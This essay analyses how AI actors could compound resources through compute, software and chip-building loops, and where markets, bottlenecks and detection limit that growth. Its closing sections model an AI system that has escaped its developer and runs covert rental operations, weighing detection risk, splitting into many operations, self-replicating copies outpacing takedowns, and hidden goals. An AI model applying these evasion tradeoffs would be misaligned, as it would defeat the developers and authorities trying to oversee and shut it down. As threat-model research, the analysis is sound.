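Each arrow in the graph has one input and one output, but running an AI model takes chips, electricity and data together. The mathematician John von Neumann had already dealt with this complication in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), a paper he read at Princeton in 1932. It describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which uses up fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of others one period later. Slower processes are split into one-period stages, with half-finished products counted as additional goods. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model has no separate consumers. Feeding workers is part of production, and all remaining output is used for production in the next period.

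Suppose one process turns one unit of computing power and one unit of fresh data into four units of computing power, and a second turns one unit of computing power into two units of data. Both use up their inputs. An actor with two units of computing power and one of data can run each process once and end up with four units of computing power and two of data. Its holdings have doubled in the same proportions, so it can double them again the same way. If both goods have the same price, the output of each process is also worth twice as much as its inputs.

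Von Neumann proves that this match between growth and financial return is general. For any list of processes that satisfies his assumptions, there is a single growth factor at which the whole economy can expand in fixed proportions, and it equals the interest factor at which no process makes a profit. It is also the highest factor at which such expansion is technically possible. Processes that would lose money at the equilibrium prices go unused. An actor in the example would ignore a third process that returned only 1.5 times its cost and would keep doubling.

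The best-route view therefore still holds when production needs several inputs, but the actor has to find the best mix of processes rather than the best single loop. If it ran out of data, for example, it couldn't keep growing at the best rate until it had made more.

Two features of the model limit its application to AI. Von Neumann assumes that doubling every input doubles every output and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, which rules out the shortages that might slow a real actor. He also notes that the growth factor can be less than one. Even the best loop might lose money, so showing that it is important does not show that AI systems will grow quickly.

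### When a detour pays

So far the actor has wanted growth in general. Suppose instead that it wants a particular resource by a particular date. If the date is far enough away, it should convert what it has into the fast-growing mix, grow there for most of the time and, near the end, convert to the resource it wants. This result is the turnpike theorem, which economists developed from von Neumann's model.

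Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the idea in 1958 after the turnpike, an American toll motorway. A driver crossing the country should take the motorway even if getting on and off it adds some distance, though local roads are better for a trip to the next village.

Suppose an actor has $1,000 worth of chips, wants as many chips as possible by a deadline, and can make the seven conversions above. It can keep its chips, assuming they hold their value, or put them through the building loop, which returns three times as many after 18 months. It can also take a detour by selling the chips at a 15% loss, which takes a month, running the rental loop, and buying chips again at a 10% loss six months before the deadline.

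| Deadline | Value of chips without the detour | Value of chips with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $1,000 | $898 |
| 9 months | $1,000 | $1,053 |
| 12 months | $1,000 | $1,701 |
| 18 months | $3,000 | $4,436 |
| 36 months | $9,000 | $78,700 |

Selling the chips and buying them back takes seven months and costs 23.5% of their value. An actor with an eight-month deadline has time for only one round of renting, which doesn't make up for this loss. With nine months, it can complete two rounds and comes out slightly ahead. With three years, it spends 29 months in the rental loop and ends up with almost nine times as many chips as it could get from the building loop.

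This actor wants hardware but owns none for most of those three years. An actor that wanted money or data would do much the same until near the end, so an observer could infer little about either actor's goal from its holdings before then.

The calculation assumes that yields stay the same until the deadline. An actor that expected hardware to become scarce would have reason to buy earlier, and one that expected the rental loop to stop paying might never join it.

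### Resources that can be in two loops at once

The best loop's rate is a limit only if a unit of value can't be in two places at once, which is true of money. If the actor in the example split every dollar it received evenly between renting and building, it would grow at only 0.067 a month, because half of each month's proceeds would be tied up for the next year and a half.

Software is different because its owner can copy it. A company that writes a more efficient program for running AI models can use it on rented chips and in its own data centre on the same day. If all of an actor's holdings could feed both loops like this, each unit would bring back 1.173 units after one month and another 3 after 18 months. The Lotka–Euler equation for the growth rate is then:

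1.173e^(−r) + 3e^(−18r) = 1

The resulting growth rate is about 0.22 a month, so holdings double every 3.2 months instead of every 4.3. Adding the building loop raises the growth rate by more than a third, even though that loop is much too slow to be worth choosing on its own.

This is the main limit of the single-loop result, and it also weakens the claim that poor yields elsewhere hardly matter. If a resource can feed several loops at once, a better yield in any of them increases growth. But 0.22 is a ceiling, because copies of a program still need processors, and an hour on a processor can serve only one loop. An actor that could copy only some of its resources would grow at a rate between 0.160 and 0.22.

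### Hanson's economy with computers as labour

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to machine intelligence in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He starts from a standard growth model in which labour, computers and other capital produce goods together. Output can pay for consumption or for more capital, and investors move their money to whichever kind of capital gives the best return. Investment can't make the supply of labour grow faster while computers only assist people, but it can once computers can do people's jobs cheaply enough.

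The model's steady growth rate, g, shows how much difference this makes:

g = (a + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves, n is the growth rate of the human population and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, γ and β measure how strongly output depends on human labour, computers and other capital, respectively. Hanson sets a at 1% a year and n at 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital, the economy grows at a familiar 4.3% a year.

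When computers can do all the work that people do, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. The top of the fraction rises from about 0.021 to 0.104, because the economy depends heavily on something that keeps getting cheaper. The bottom falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because reinvested output can buy more of the inputs that produce it. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

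Hanson also considers an economy in which some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because customers like being served by a person. If these jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months. One closed conversion therefore makes the doubling time 50% longer, which is more than one would expect from the best-route view, but growth is still about seven times faster than before.

The model is weak for this purpose because it leaves out delays. Hanson assumes that people can produce and start using any kind of capital instantly, and that it never wears out. His model therefore can't be used to decide whether money should go into a quick loop or a slow one. He also takes the falling price of computers as given, so most of the acceleration comes from a trend outside the model. In a variant where technology improves with experience, growth can become so rapid that the model has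 no steady rate, and he sets this variant aside to keep his estimates conservative.

Hanson also looked to economic history for support. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that each past era of growth gave way to one 60 to 250 times faster, and that each changeover took less time than the old economy had needed to double. This fits the idea that resources move quickly once a better loop becomes available. But there have been only a few such changes, and they can't establish that another is coming or how fast it would be.

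### Yudkowsky and the highest interest rate

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest to stating the best-route view directly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that a rational agent choosing among investments will take the one with the highest interest rate, meaning the greatest multiplication per unit of time. If the agent can keep reinvesting, an investment that returns 1.001 times the input in an hour is far better than one that returns 100 times the input in a year, because the hourly investment would multiply the agent's holdings by about 6,300 over the year.

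He concludes that an AI trying to become more capable would first improve its own software. It would then buy more processor time, which would also make further software improvements more valuable. Building chip factories is so slow that he expects an AI to do it only if every quicker improvement has stalled.

Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Most neutrons appear immediately when an atom splits, but about 0.6% come later, from the decay of the fragments. The chain reaction needed these late neutrons to grow, so the reactor's output doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

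The preference for the highest rate is simple arithmetic, but it is less certain that software offers that rate. Yudkowsky's support for this claim is indirect. He argues, for example, that human intelligence evolved without each improvement taking much longer than the last, and that human thinking is far from the best possible design. He also says that if each improvement in AI required exponentially more work, the software loop would soon fizzle out, and an agent following his rule would have to turn to something slower.

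### Three feedback loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, compares three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the first, AI systems write better AI software. In the second, they design better chips for existing factories to make. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and run them. The table shows the researchers' own estimates, and they describe their estimates of the odds and the room to grow as very rough.

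| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

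Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra hardware. It doubles when a program can do the same work on half the chips. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine factors of ten to the last row.

Acceleration requires more than growth, because each doubling has to come sooner than the last. This happens if doubling the research effort more than doubles what it produces. The software loop has only even odds of accelerating, because past research gives uncertain estimates of whether this holds. The chances don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

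Forethought's advice to an actor in a hurry is close to Yudkowsky's. Such an actor would start with the improvements that have the shortest delays, especially changes to already trained models, and move to the next shortest as those run out. It would also try to shorten the delays, for instance by finding faster ways to build factories.

The quickest loop in the table is also the least likely to accelerate, which is a reason for caution about this order. Its short delays make it the best place to start, but it may not stay the best. Using up all twelve factors of ten, or about 40 doublings, would take ten years at the recent pace of about one doubling every three months, and much less with acceleration. But in one of Forethought's scenarios, the software loop grows quickly and then slows after only about three factors of ten. The actor then has to wait for chip designs and factories, and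 growth may be slow for some time before it picks up again.

The three loops only partly compete. Forethought expects the earlier loops to keep running when later ones begin, since better AI software also helps design chips and run factories. It estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three would. Adding a slow loop therefore makes accelerating growth more likely even when a faster one is available, as in the copying example.

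80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a related disagreement among people who study the subject. One camp thinks the software loop matters most and could transform AI within 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots becoming the main drivers later. The other expects little from software alone and thinks chips and robots would drive a change that takes 5 to 20 years. Both camps could accept that the best loop sets the pace, since they disagree about which loop that is.

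### Knowing which loop is best

The best loop was easy to find because the numbers for each arrow were given. A real actor would have to learn what its work sells for, how long a supplier takes and how much it loses at each step. It could spend so long on failed trials that an excellent loop would make little difference.

A loop is easy to test when it is short and the test takes little money. Suppose an actor has 20 loops to choose from, each a month long. One returns 1.173 times the input, and the other 19 return 0.9 times. If the actor divides its holdings equally among them, it loses 8.6% in the first month. It then knows which loop works and can more than recover the loss in the second month by using only that one. But if each loop took 18 months, as the building loop does, the first round of testing would take that long too. An actor that learns by trial will therefore tend to prefer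 quick loops, even when a slow one is better.

Yudkowsky considers a version of this problem, in which fast thinking is of little use without equally fast ways to observe and act on the world. He writes that doubling the speed at which astronomers think might only make them twice as frustrated about waiting for telescope time. He replies that a rational agent would invest in whatever was holding it back. He also argues that most laboratories close at night, so their researchers must be limiting them more than their equipment is. And he thinks a capable AI could learn much more from existing data than people have. He concedes that the time needed to build new instruments could slow an AI's growth, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

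This reply has some force because a highly capable AI would be good at planning. Such an AI could rule out many bad loops by calculation and design informative tests for the rest. Yudkowsky adds that options nobody has thought of yet should raise our estimate of what it could achieve, because it would use only the good ones.

That last argument depends on the AI being able to tell which loop grows fastest before it commits to one. If it estimates the growth rates of a hundred loops, with some error in each, and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will usually have picked one it overestimated. If that loop relies on a rental contract, the AI could discover the mistake after a month and try something else, but if it relies on a data centre, the AI would have spent the money long before it found out.

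## The view that the scarcest step sets the pace

An actor that has found its best loop may still run out of something the loop needs. The earlier calculations put no limit on how much each conversion could handle, so $1,000 and $1 billion grew at the same rate. If every good route passes through the same few conversions with limited capacity, a better route helps only until those conversions are full.

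### Why routes converge

The rental, building and software loops all need running chips. Chips need electricity, and people or robots have to build the factories, power lines and data centres. An actor can avoid an expensive conversion unless every route uses it. All three growing loops in the network of seven conversions turn computing power into work, so together they can't produce more work than the available chips allow.

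Better AI could make the convergence stronger. If AI systems can write, negotiate and design at almost no cost, most of the remaining time and money will go to the steps they can't speed up. Competition has a similar effect, since actors that find the same profitable loop will bid for the same chips. On this view, an actor's route affects how soon it reaches the limit set by the scarcest step, but not how fast it grows afterwards.

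### Growth before and after a step fills

Suppose an actor in the rental loop begins by spending $1,000 a month on computing power, and suppliers have $1 million worth a month to rent. If the supply never grows, the actor will be renting all of it after about 43 months. It will then earn $1.17 million a month but be able to spend only $1 million of that on computing power, so its savings will rise by $173,000 a month while its computing power stays the same.

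If the supply grows at a rate g, which is slower than the loop's rate r, the time until the step fills is:

t = ln(supply / actor's spending) / (r − g)

Both amounts are starting values. If supply grows by 3% a month, the actor reaches the limit after 53 months. Its computing power then doubles every 23 months instead of every 4.3.

The table compares this actor with one that sells its work for 10% more and so grows at 0.255 a month.

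| Month | Monthly spending with a sale yield of 1.30 | Monthly spending with a sale yield of 1.43 | Supply for rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $46,000 | $456,000 | $2.0 million |
| 36 | $315,000 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 48 | $2.1 million | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 60 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

After two years, the better loop supports ten times as much computing power, but after five years it supports no more than the other one. Its owner earns more money but can't rent more computing power with it.

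The owner could spend the surplus on building data centres, which would add to the supply. A slow loop that was not worth running before may therefore become the best use of money once the fast loop can absorb no more. The owner can still choose between routes, but only those that expand the scarcest step are useful.

Leading AI companies may be approaching such a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold. If both companies kept up OpenAI's pace from a 20% share, they would have about 80% of the world's computing power within five years and, by the formula above, all of it after 5.6 years. They could then grow only as fast as the world's supply.

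Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and other developers will compete for the same chips. Keeping up fourfold growth after the companies run out of room would require the world's spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### When one delay dominates

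A slow step can limit growth even if it has unlimited capacity. Suppose construction takes 15 of the building loop's 18 months. If AI made everything else instant, the loop time would fall to 15 months and the growth rate would rise from 0.061 to 0.073 a month, an increase of only 20%. Halving the construction time alone would raise the growth rate by 71%.

Computer engineers call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law. If a program spends five sixths of its running time on work that extra processors can't speed up, adding processors can't make the program more than 1.2 times as fast.

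### Substitutes and complements

How much a scarce input limits production depends on whether something else can replace it. A factory short of electricity may be able to burn gas, but a bicycle maker short of wheels can't use more frames instead.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

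Suppose that a laboratory's output depends equally on chips, K, and AI work, W:

output = (½K^ρ + ½W^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At the start, K, W and output are all 1. The table shows what happens to output if the laboratory gets more AI work but no more chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the work | Output with 100 times the work | Output with unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
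| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the number of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited AI work can only double output. Output can grow without limit when the elasticity is 1, though each doubling requires four times as much work. Hanson's model uses an elasticity of 1, so reserving some jobs for people slowed growth in that model but didn't stop it.

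Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks in an economy are strong complements, or "weak links". Their baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. They base it on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and they explain why the figure for tasks should be no higher. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have risen.

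In their model, growth explodes only once machines can do every task that people now do. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

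Under that reply, weak links still matter while they last, and the disagreement is over how long that will be. The historical evidence can't settle this, because it comes from machines that could do only some tasks. It also covers whole economies, whereas a single company can buy from others whatever its own AI does badly. A weak link in the economy therefore need not be one for the company until the company becomes very large.

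*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a milder assumption. Its model of technological progress combines thinking with physical labour and equipment at an elasticity of 1, and gives thinking a weight of about 0.7. A hundred times as much thinking, with the same physical labour and equipment, would produce 25 times as much research effort. At an elasticity of 0.3, the lack of additional physical labour and equipment would keep research effort from doubling.

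### A model of the whole loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model that puts such limits into a loop of investment, computing power, automation and reinvestment. It works as follows:

1. The economy divides its output between consumption, chips, research into better chips and software, and other equipment.
2. Chips and software together determine the supply of effective computing power.
3. Some of that computing power goes into training larger AI models, which can do more kinds of work. Over the range in which automation happens, each tenfold increase in training automates the same additional share of tasks.
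4. The rest runs the models as "digital workers". Their number is the computing power available for a task divided by what one worker needs.
5. People, digital workers and equipment produce more output, and the economy divides it again.

In the model, chips become more expensive when the world tries to add them quickly. One chip costs about $30,000, and a few chips cost proportionally more. But costs rise faster than the square of the rate at which the world expands its stock, because suppliers of parts and factories can't keep up. For illustration, this report uses an exponent of 3 and a time scale of one year. With those settings, adding 10% to the stock in a year would cost about 10% more than the chips' normal price. Adding 100% would cost 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 200% would cost 4.3 times.

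About 30% of the chip stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the economy has to keep buying chips to maintain it. Tasks are complements, so the ones only people can do limit how much the rest can contribute. Users of the model can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. The model also sets a final limit on the heat that computers can release, based on the most efficient conventional chips physically possible running on 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth.

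In *GATE*, better software improves every existing chip, while a better chip design improves only new ones. An economy that can't get more chips can therefore still increase its effective computing power.

The model is more useful for showing how the limits interact than for predicting which one an AI company will meet first. It has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, and no prices or competing firms. It doesn't separately track electricity or chip-making capacity, which are left for later versions, and it omits data and the effects of AI on research outside computing.

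### Growth when computers can do all the work

The limit could remain even after AI has learned to do every job. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Restrepo (2025) imagines an economy in which enough computing power can replace any kind of human work, including physical work, which machines would do. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and fine dining might be accessory.

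Restrepo proves that such an economy eventually automates all of its bottlenecks. If it left one to people, their limited number would hold back everything else, and computing power would be worth more in that work than in any other. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output is proportional to computing power plus a fixed contribution from people. As computing power grows, people's contribution becomes negligible, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power.

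Automating science raises the rate but doesn't break the connection. If the economy devotes a constant share of its computing power to research, output grows at:

g(output) = g(computing power) × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 45%. Output could grow explosively only if computing power did so first.

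This is the clearest theoretical support for the scarcest-step view, but much of that support comes from the assumptions. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. But in the building loop, extra output pays for extra chips, so output and computing power could speed each other up. He also assumes that the computing power needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, which limits what the software loop can do. His result therefore shows what growth would depend on in the long run, but not that growth would be slow.

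His account of the transition also allows a different step to be the scarcest. If computing power is plentiful before AI can do most jobs, each task becomes automated as soon as somebody works out how. Further automation would then depend mainly on better AI, and more chips would make little difference.

### How prices enforce the limit

The rental loop described so far runs at full speed until the supply is gone. In a market, an actor would slow down earlier, because its purchases raise the price of computing power and its sales lower the price of work.

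Suppose that for each 1% of the rental market the actor takes, it pays 0.5% more for all its computing power and gets 0.5% less for all its work. The loop gain then falls as the actor grows:

| Share of the rental market | Growth rate per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.159 | 4.4 months |
| 1% | 0.150 | 4.6 months |
| 5% | 0.110 | 6.3 months |
| 10% | 0.060 | 12 months |
| 15% | 0.010 | 73 months |

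The loop stops growing when the actor holds 16% of the market's computing power, although others still hold the rest. An actor that wanted the highest monthly profit would stop at about 8%. Past that point, it loses more from worse prices on everything it already buys and sells than it gains from the extra business.

Large customers do affect real rental prices. According to Epoch AI, the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Prices can also fall when a large customer leaves. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese account of research by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reported that SpaceX began offering about 50,000 of its older chips at about 23% below the going rate after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them.

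Size can also bring discounts. In the same month, SpaceX cut its prices for small groups of newer chips by 20–35%, which only brought them down to about what Anthropic and Google were already paying in bulk. A large buyer may therefore raise the market price and still pay less than its smaller competitors. The invented figures above leave out these discounts, so they would overstate how early a company with good contracts slows down.

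### New supply

High prices give suppliers a reason to expand. For most of 2026, suppliers had committed nearly all new chips to contracts of up to five years, which left few for shorter leases. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), another Chinese report on SemiAnalysis's figures, reported that prices for Nvidia's best chips fell by 10% in November. For most contracts, this was the first monthly drop on record. Several large projects were about to add chips to the short-term market, and buyers could reserve 20,000 at once for the following February. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

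This is good evidence against treating the supply as fixed, but weaker evidence against the scarcest-step view, which predicts that a capped actor will grow as fast as the supply does. Higher prices can raise that rate, but the actor still has to wait while builders add supply, and rivals can also rent what is added.

The surplus shows how quickly the scarcest step can change. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups seemed to have rented more servers than they could use. For those companies, the scarcest step was probably finding enough profitable work for the servers.

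### Better software on the same chips

An actor that can't get more chips could get more out of the ones it has. Studies cited in *GATE*, the latest from 2024, found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 9 to 16 months. Forethought's more recent figure was that software progress doubled about every three months. An actor that sustained that rate on a fixed number of chips would increase its effective computing power faster than the rental loop did before it filled. It would earn proportionally more only if the price of its work didn't fall, which is unlikely if its competitors have the same software.

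The software loop also depends on whether researchers can make progress without more chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this with 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. These changes give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers good substitutes.

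But the leading models also grew, so running an experiment at close to their size took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. AI researchers would then achieve little without more chips. Software progress could still accelerate if each advance made the next one sufficiently easier, but then a fixed team of human researchers could set off the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

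Their data can't show which estimate is right. They had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, which could badly distort the second estimate in particular. The answer may also depend on how well AI researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn enough from these, they need fewer large ones.

Better software can also remove a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that get more AI work out of each chip from improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do. When tasks are complements, doing more of the work AI already does soon stops helping, so taking over new tasks matters more. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show whether chips would become the next bottleneck.

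### How large an actor has to be

A small actor can stay below these limits for years. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was running at the end of 2025. An actor that began with ten and grew at the rental loop's rate would need five years to reach 1% of that number. If the world's supply kept tripling every year, the actor would need almost twelve years to reach a 1% share.

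In the price example, the best-route view works well up to about 1% of the market, where the actor still grows at 94% of its original rate. At 10%, it grows at less than 40% of that rate, and easing the scarcest step matters more than choosing among loops that all depend on it. At the end of 2025, these shares would have been about 160,000 and 1.6 million chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably 1 million or more, so both were already large enough for the scarcest step to matter. The exact percentages depend on the example's invented price effects, but on any reasonable assumptions the scarcest step matters far more to a leading AI company than to an actor renting a few servers.

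The limit comes much earlier for an actor that needs many chips in one place. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and wants to rent more, said November's price fall mainly affected groups of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections, according to 凤凰网. Rents for large, well-connected groups were still rising sharply. Starting from ten chips, the rental loop would reach 5,000 in a little over three years. An actor selling ordinary AI work could then rent a second small group elsewhere, but an actor training a large model would have to compete with the biggest companies.

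Many small actors can also fill a step's capacity together. If 10,000 AI agents each rented 160 chips, they would together have 10% of the world's supply, though each would have no more than a thousandth of 1%. Their combined growth would raise computing prices and lower pay for all of them, even though no single agent was large enough to affect either.

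## The view that long routes fail before they pay

Limited capacity mainly affects large actors. Someone may stop a small actor working without permission before it grows large enough to reach those limits. If that usually happens, the number of conversions in a route and the time they take matter more than the route's return without interference. The argument applies to an AI system that has escaped its developer or is misusing its owner's machines, but hardly applies to a company that trades openly.

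### Why each step makes hiding harder

An AI system that tries to run the building loop in secret needs customers, a payment processor, a hardware supplier, a landlord, an electricity company and people to install the machines. Any of them can refuse the deal or ask who is behind it, and most keep records. Months pass between paying for the hardware and earning anything from it, and the system could lose everything at any point in that time.

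Some of these parties can stop the loop without discovering anything. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that covers its own costs but depends on a single host, or on an account that requires proof of identity. A shutdown at either point can disable the agent, however much money it has saved.

The agent's own mistakes are another danger. Qu and colleagues point out that agents rely on their own earlier outputs, so a small early error can spread through everything that follows. Long jobs give such errors more time to grow. A botched order or a broken promise also gives a customer or supplier a reason to look more closely.

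The earlier formulas attached a risk to each step only at the moment the actor took it, but records make that risk last. Suppose each step leaves one record, and each record has a 0.2% chance per month of leading someone to the actor. The rental loop adds three records a month, so its risk rate rises by 0.006 every month. After t months, its expected holdings have multiplied by:

e^(0.160t − 0.003t²)

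The first term is the loop's growth and the second is the accumulated risk. The risk grows with the square of the time, so it eventually outweighs the growth. Expected holdings peak after about 27 months at 8.4 times the starting amount, when the actor has a 12% chance of still being free. After 53 months, expected holdings have fallen back to the starting amount. A smaller risk per record would only postpone the peak.

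This result depends on records staying useful to investigators forever. If they became useless after a year, the risk rate would level off at 0.072 a month, and expected holdings would keep growing at 0.088 a month.

### One large holding or ten small ones

In the earlier example, a single rental operation had a 23% chance of lasting two years, and dividing the money among ten gave a 93% chance that at least one would. This assumed that investigators who caught one operation would learn nothing about the others. The table keeps the 2% risk per step but adds a chance that each discovery leads investigators to all ten.

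| Chance that one discovery exposes all ten | Chance that at least one operation lasts two years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 17% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 100% | Less than one in a million |

If about one discovery in six exposes everything, the ten operations are no safer than one large holding. At higher rates, splitting is riskier, because ten operations go through ten times as many steps and a mistake at any step can end all ten. Expected holdings fall too, and at a 10% chance of exposure they are about $5,300 after two years instead of $10,800.

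Operations can also fail together even if the discovery of one doesn't lead to the discovery of others. A cloud company might change its rules and shut them all out on the same day. If about half of the 2% risk came from events like this, ten operations would have a 48% chance that at least one lasted two years. A hundred operations would do barely better, because the chance of avoiding every such event is only 48.5%.

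Qu and colleagues discuss one such link. If all copies of an agent share one cryptocurrency wallet, the developer who set it up can stop them by withdrawing the money. Copies with separate wallets would be harder to stop but would earn their developer nothing, so Qu and colleagues expect designs that send money back to the developer to appear first. Early families of agents may therefore be fairly easy to trace or cut off from funds, though copies that pay the developer a share and keep the rest could carry on without the shared wallet.

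### Starting copies faster than others remove them

For a family of copies to persist, in Qu and colleagues' condition, the rate at which new ones start must exceed the rate at which people shut them down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose each copy starts another at a rate of 0.20 a month and copies are taken down at a rate of 0.10 a month. The expected number of copies then grows at a rate of 0.10 a month and doubles about every seven months. Each copy lasts ten months on average, but its descendants can keep running after all the original copies are gone.

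The rate at which new copies start depends on money. If a new copy costs as much as an existing copy holds, and copies grow their money through the rental loop, their number can't increase faster than 0.160 a month, not counting takedowns. The family then keeps growing only if the average copy lasts more than 6.3 months. If the loop were less profitable, copies would have to last longer, and if it lost money, it couldn't support new copies for long at any takedown rate.

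The inequality is also a poor guide to survival if takedowns come all at once. Suppose that, besides the individual takedowns, a sweep removes every copy once a year on average. The combined takedown rate is 0.183 a month, still below the starting rate of 0.20, so the expected number of copies still grows. But the family has only a 5% chance of going three years without a sweep.

The takedown rate per copy may also change with the number of copies. If a team of investigators can close ten copies a month regardless of how many there are, and each copy starts 0.20 new ones a month, the team will eliminate a family of 40 in about eight months, but a family of 60 will grow to about 160 within a year. If investigators learned from each case, the takedown rate per copy could instead rise with the size of the family, because a larger family would give them more cases to learn from.

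Qu and colleagues expect the most advanced agents to change their tactics and code in response to such countermeasures, though they acknowledge that agents can't yet do this reliably. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents are but wouldn't prevent them from existing. That may be right, but a few agents that survive without growing would be a much smaller problem than a family of agents whose resources compound.

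### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main reply to this view is that multiplying the chances of success at each step can make almost anything look impossible. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. Once Trump had passed the first four, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

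Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the start. His complaint is about the method, in which he finds three common errors:

- People estimate later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded.
- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so they can make the answer as small as they like by listing more stages.

All three can affect estimates of how far an AI system would get. Suppose half of a group of agents pass each check 95% of the time, and the other half pass 45% of the time. The average is 70%, and if every agent passed at that rate, each would have a 12% chance of passing six checks. But an agent chosen at random from this group has a 37% chance, because the agents that survive the early checks are mostly the better ones. An agent that has passed five checks has a 94% chance of passing the sixth.

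Moderate guesses about each step's chance of success are a problem because small differences compound. A forecaster who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance will give the whole route an 11% chance. If the right figure for each step is 95%, the route has a 60% chance.

Ignoring retries has a larger effect. If the actor gets one attempt at each step, a route of five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, works about once in 400 times. If the actor can attempt each step up to four times, the chance rises to 25%. But this assumes that failures are harmless. If one failure in ten gets the actor caught, the chance falls to 15%.

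Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to calling this a fallacy, since the multiplication gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. People can also use the label as an excuse to reject a long list of steps without saying which estimate is wrong.

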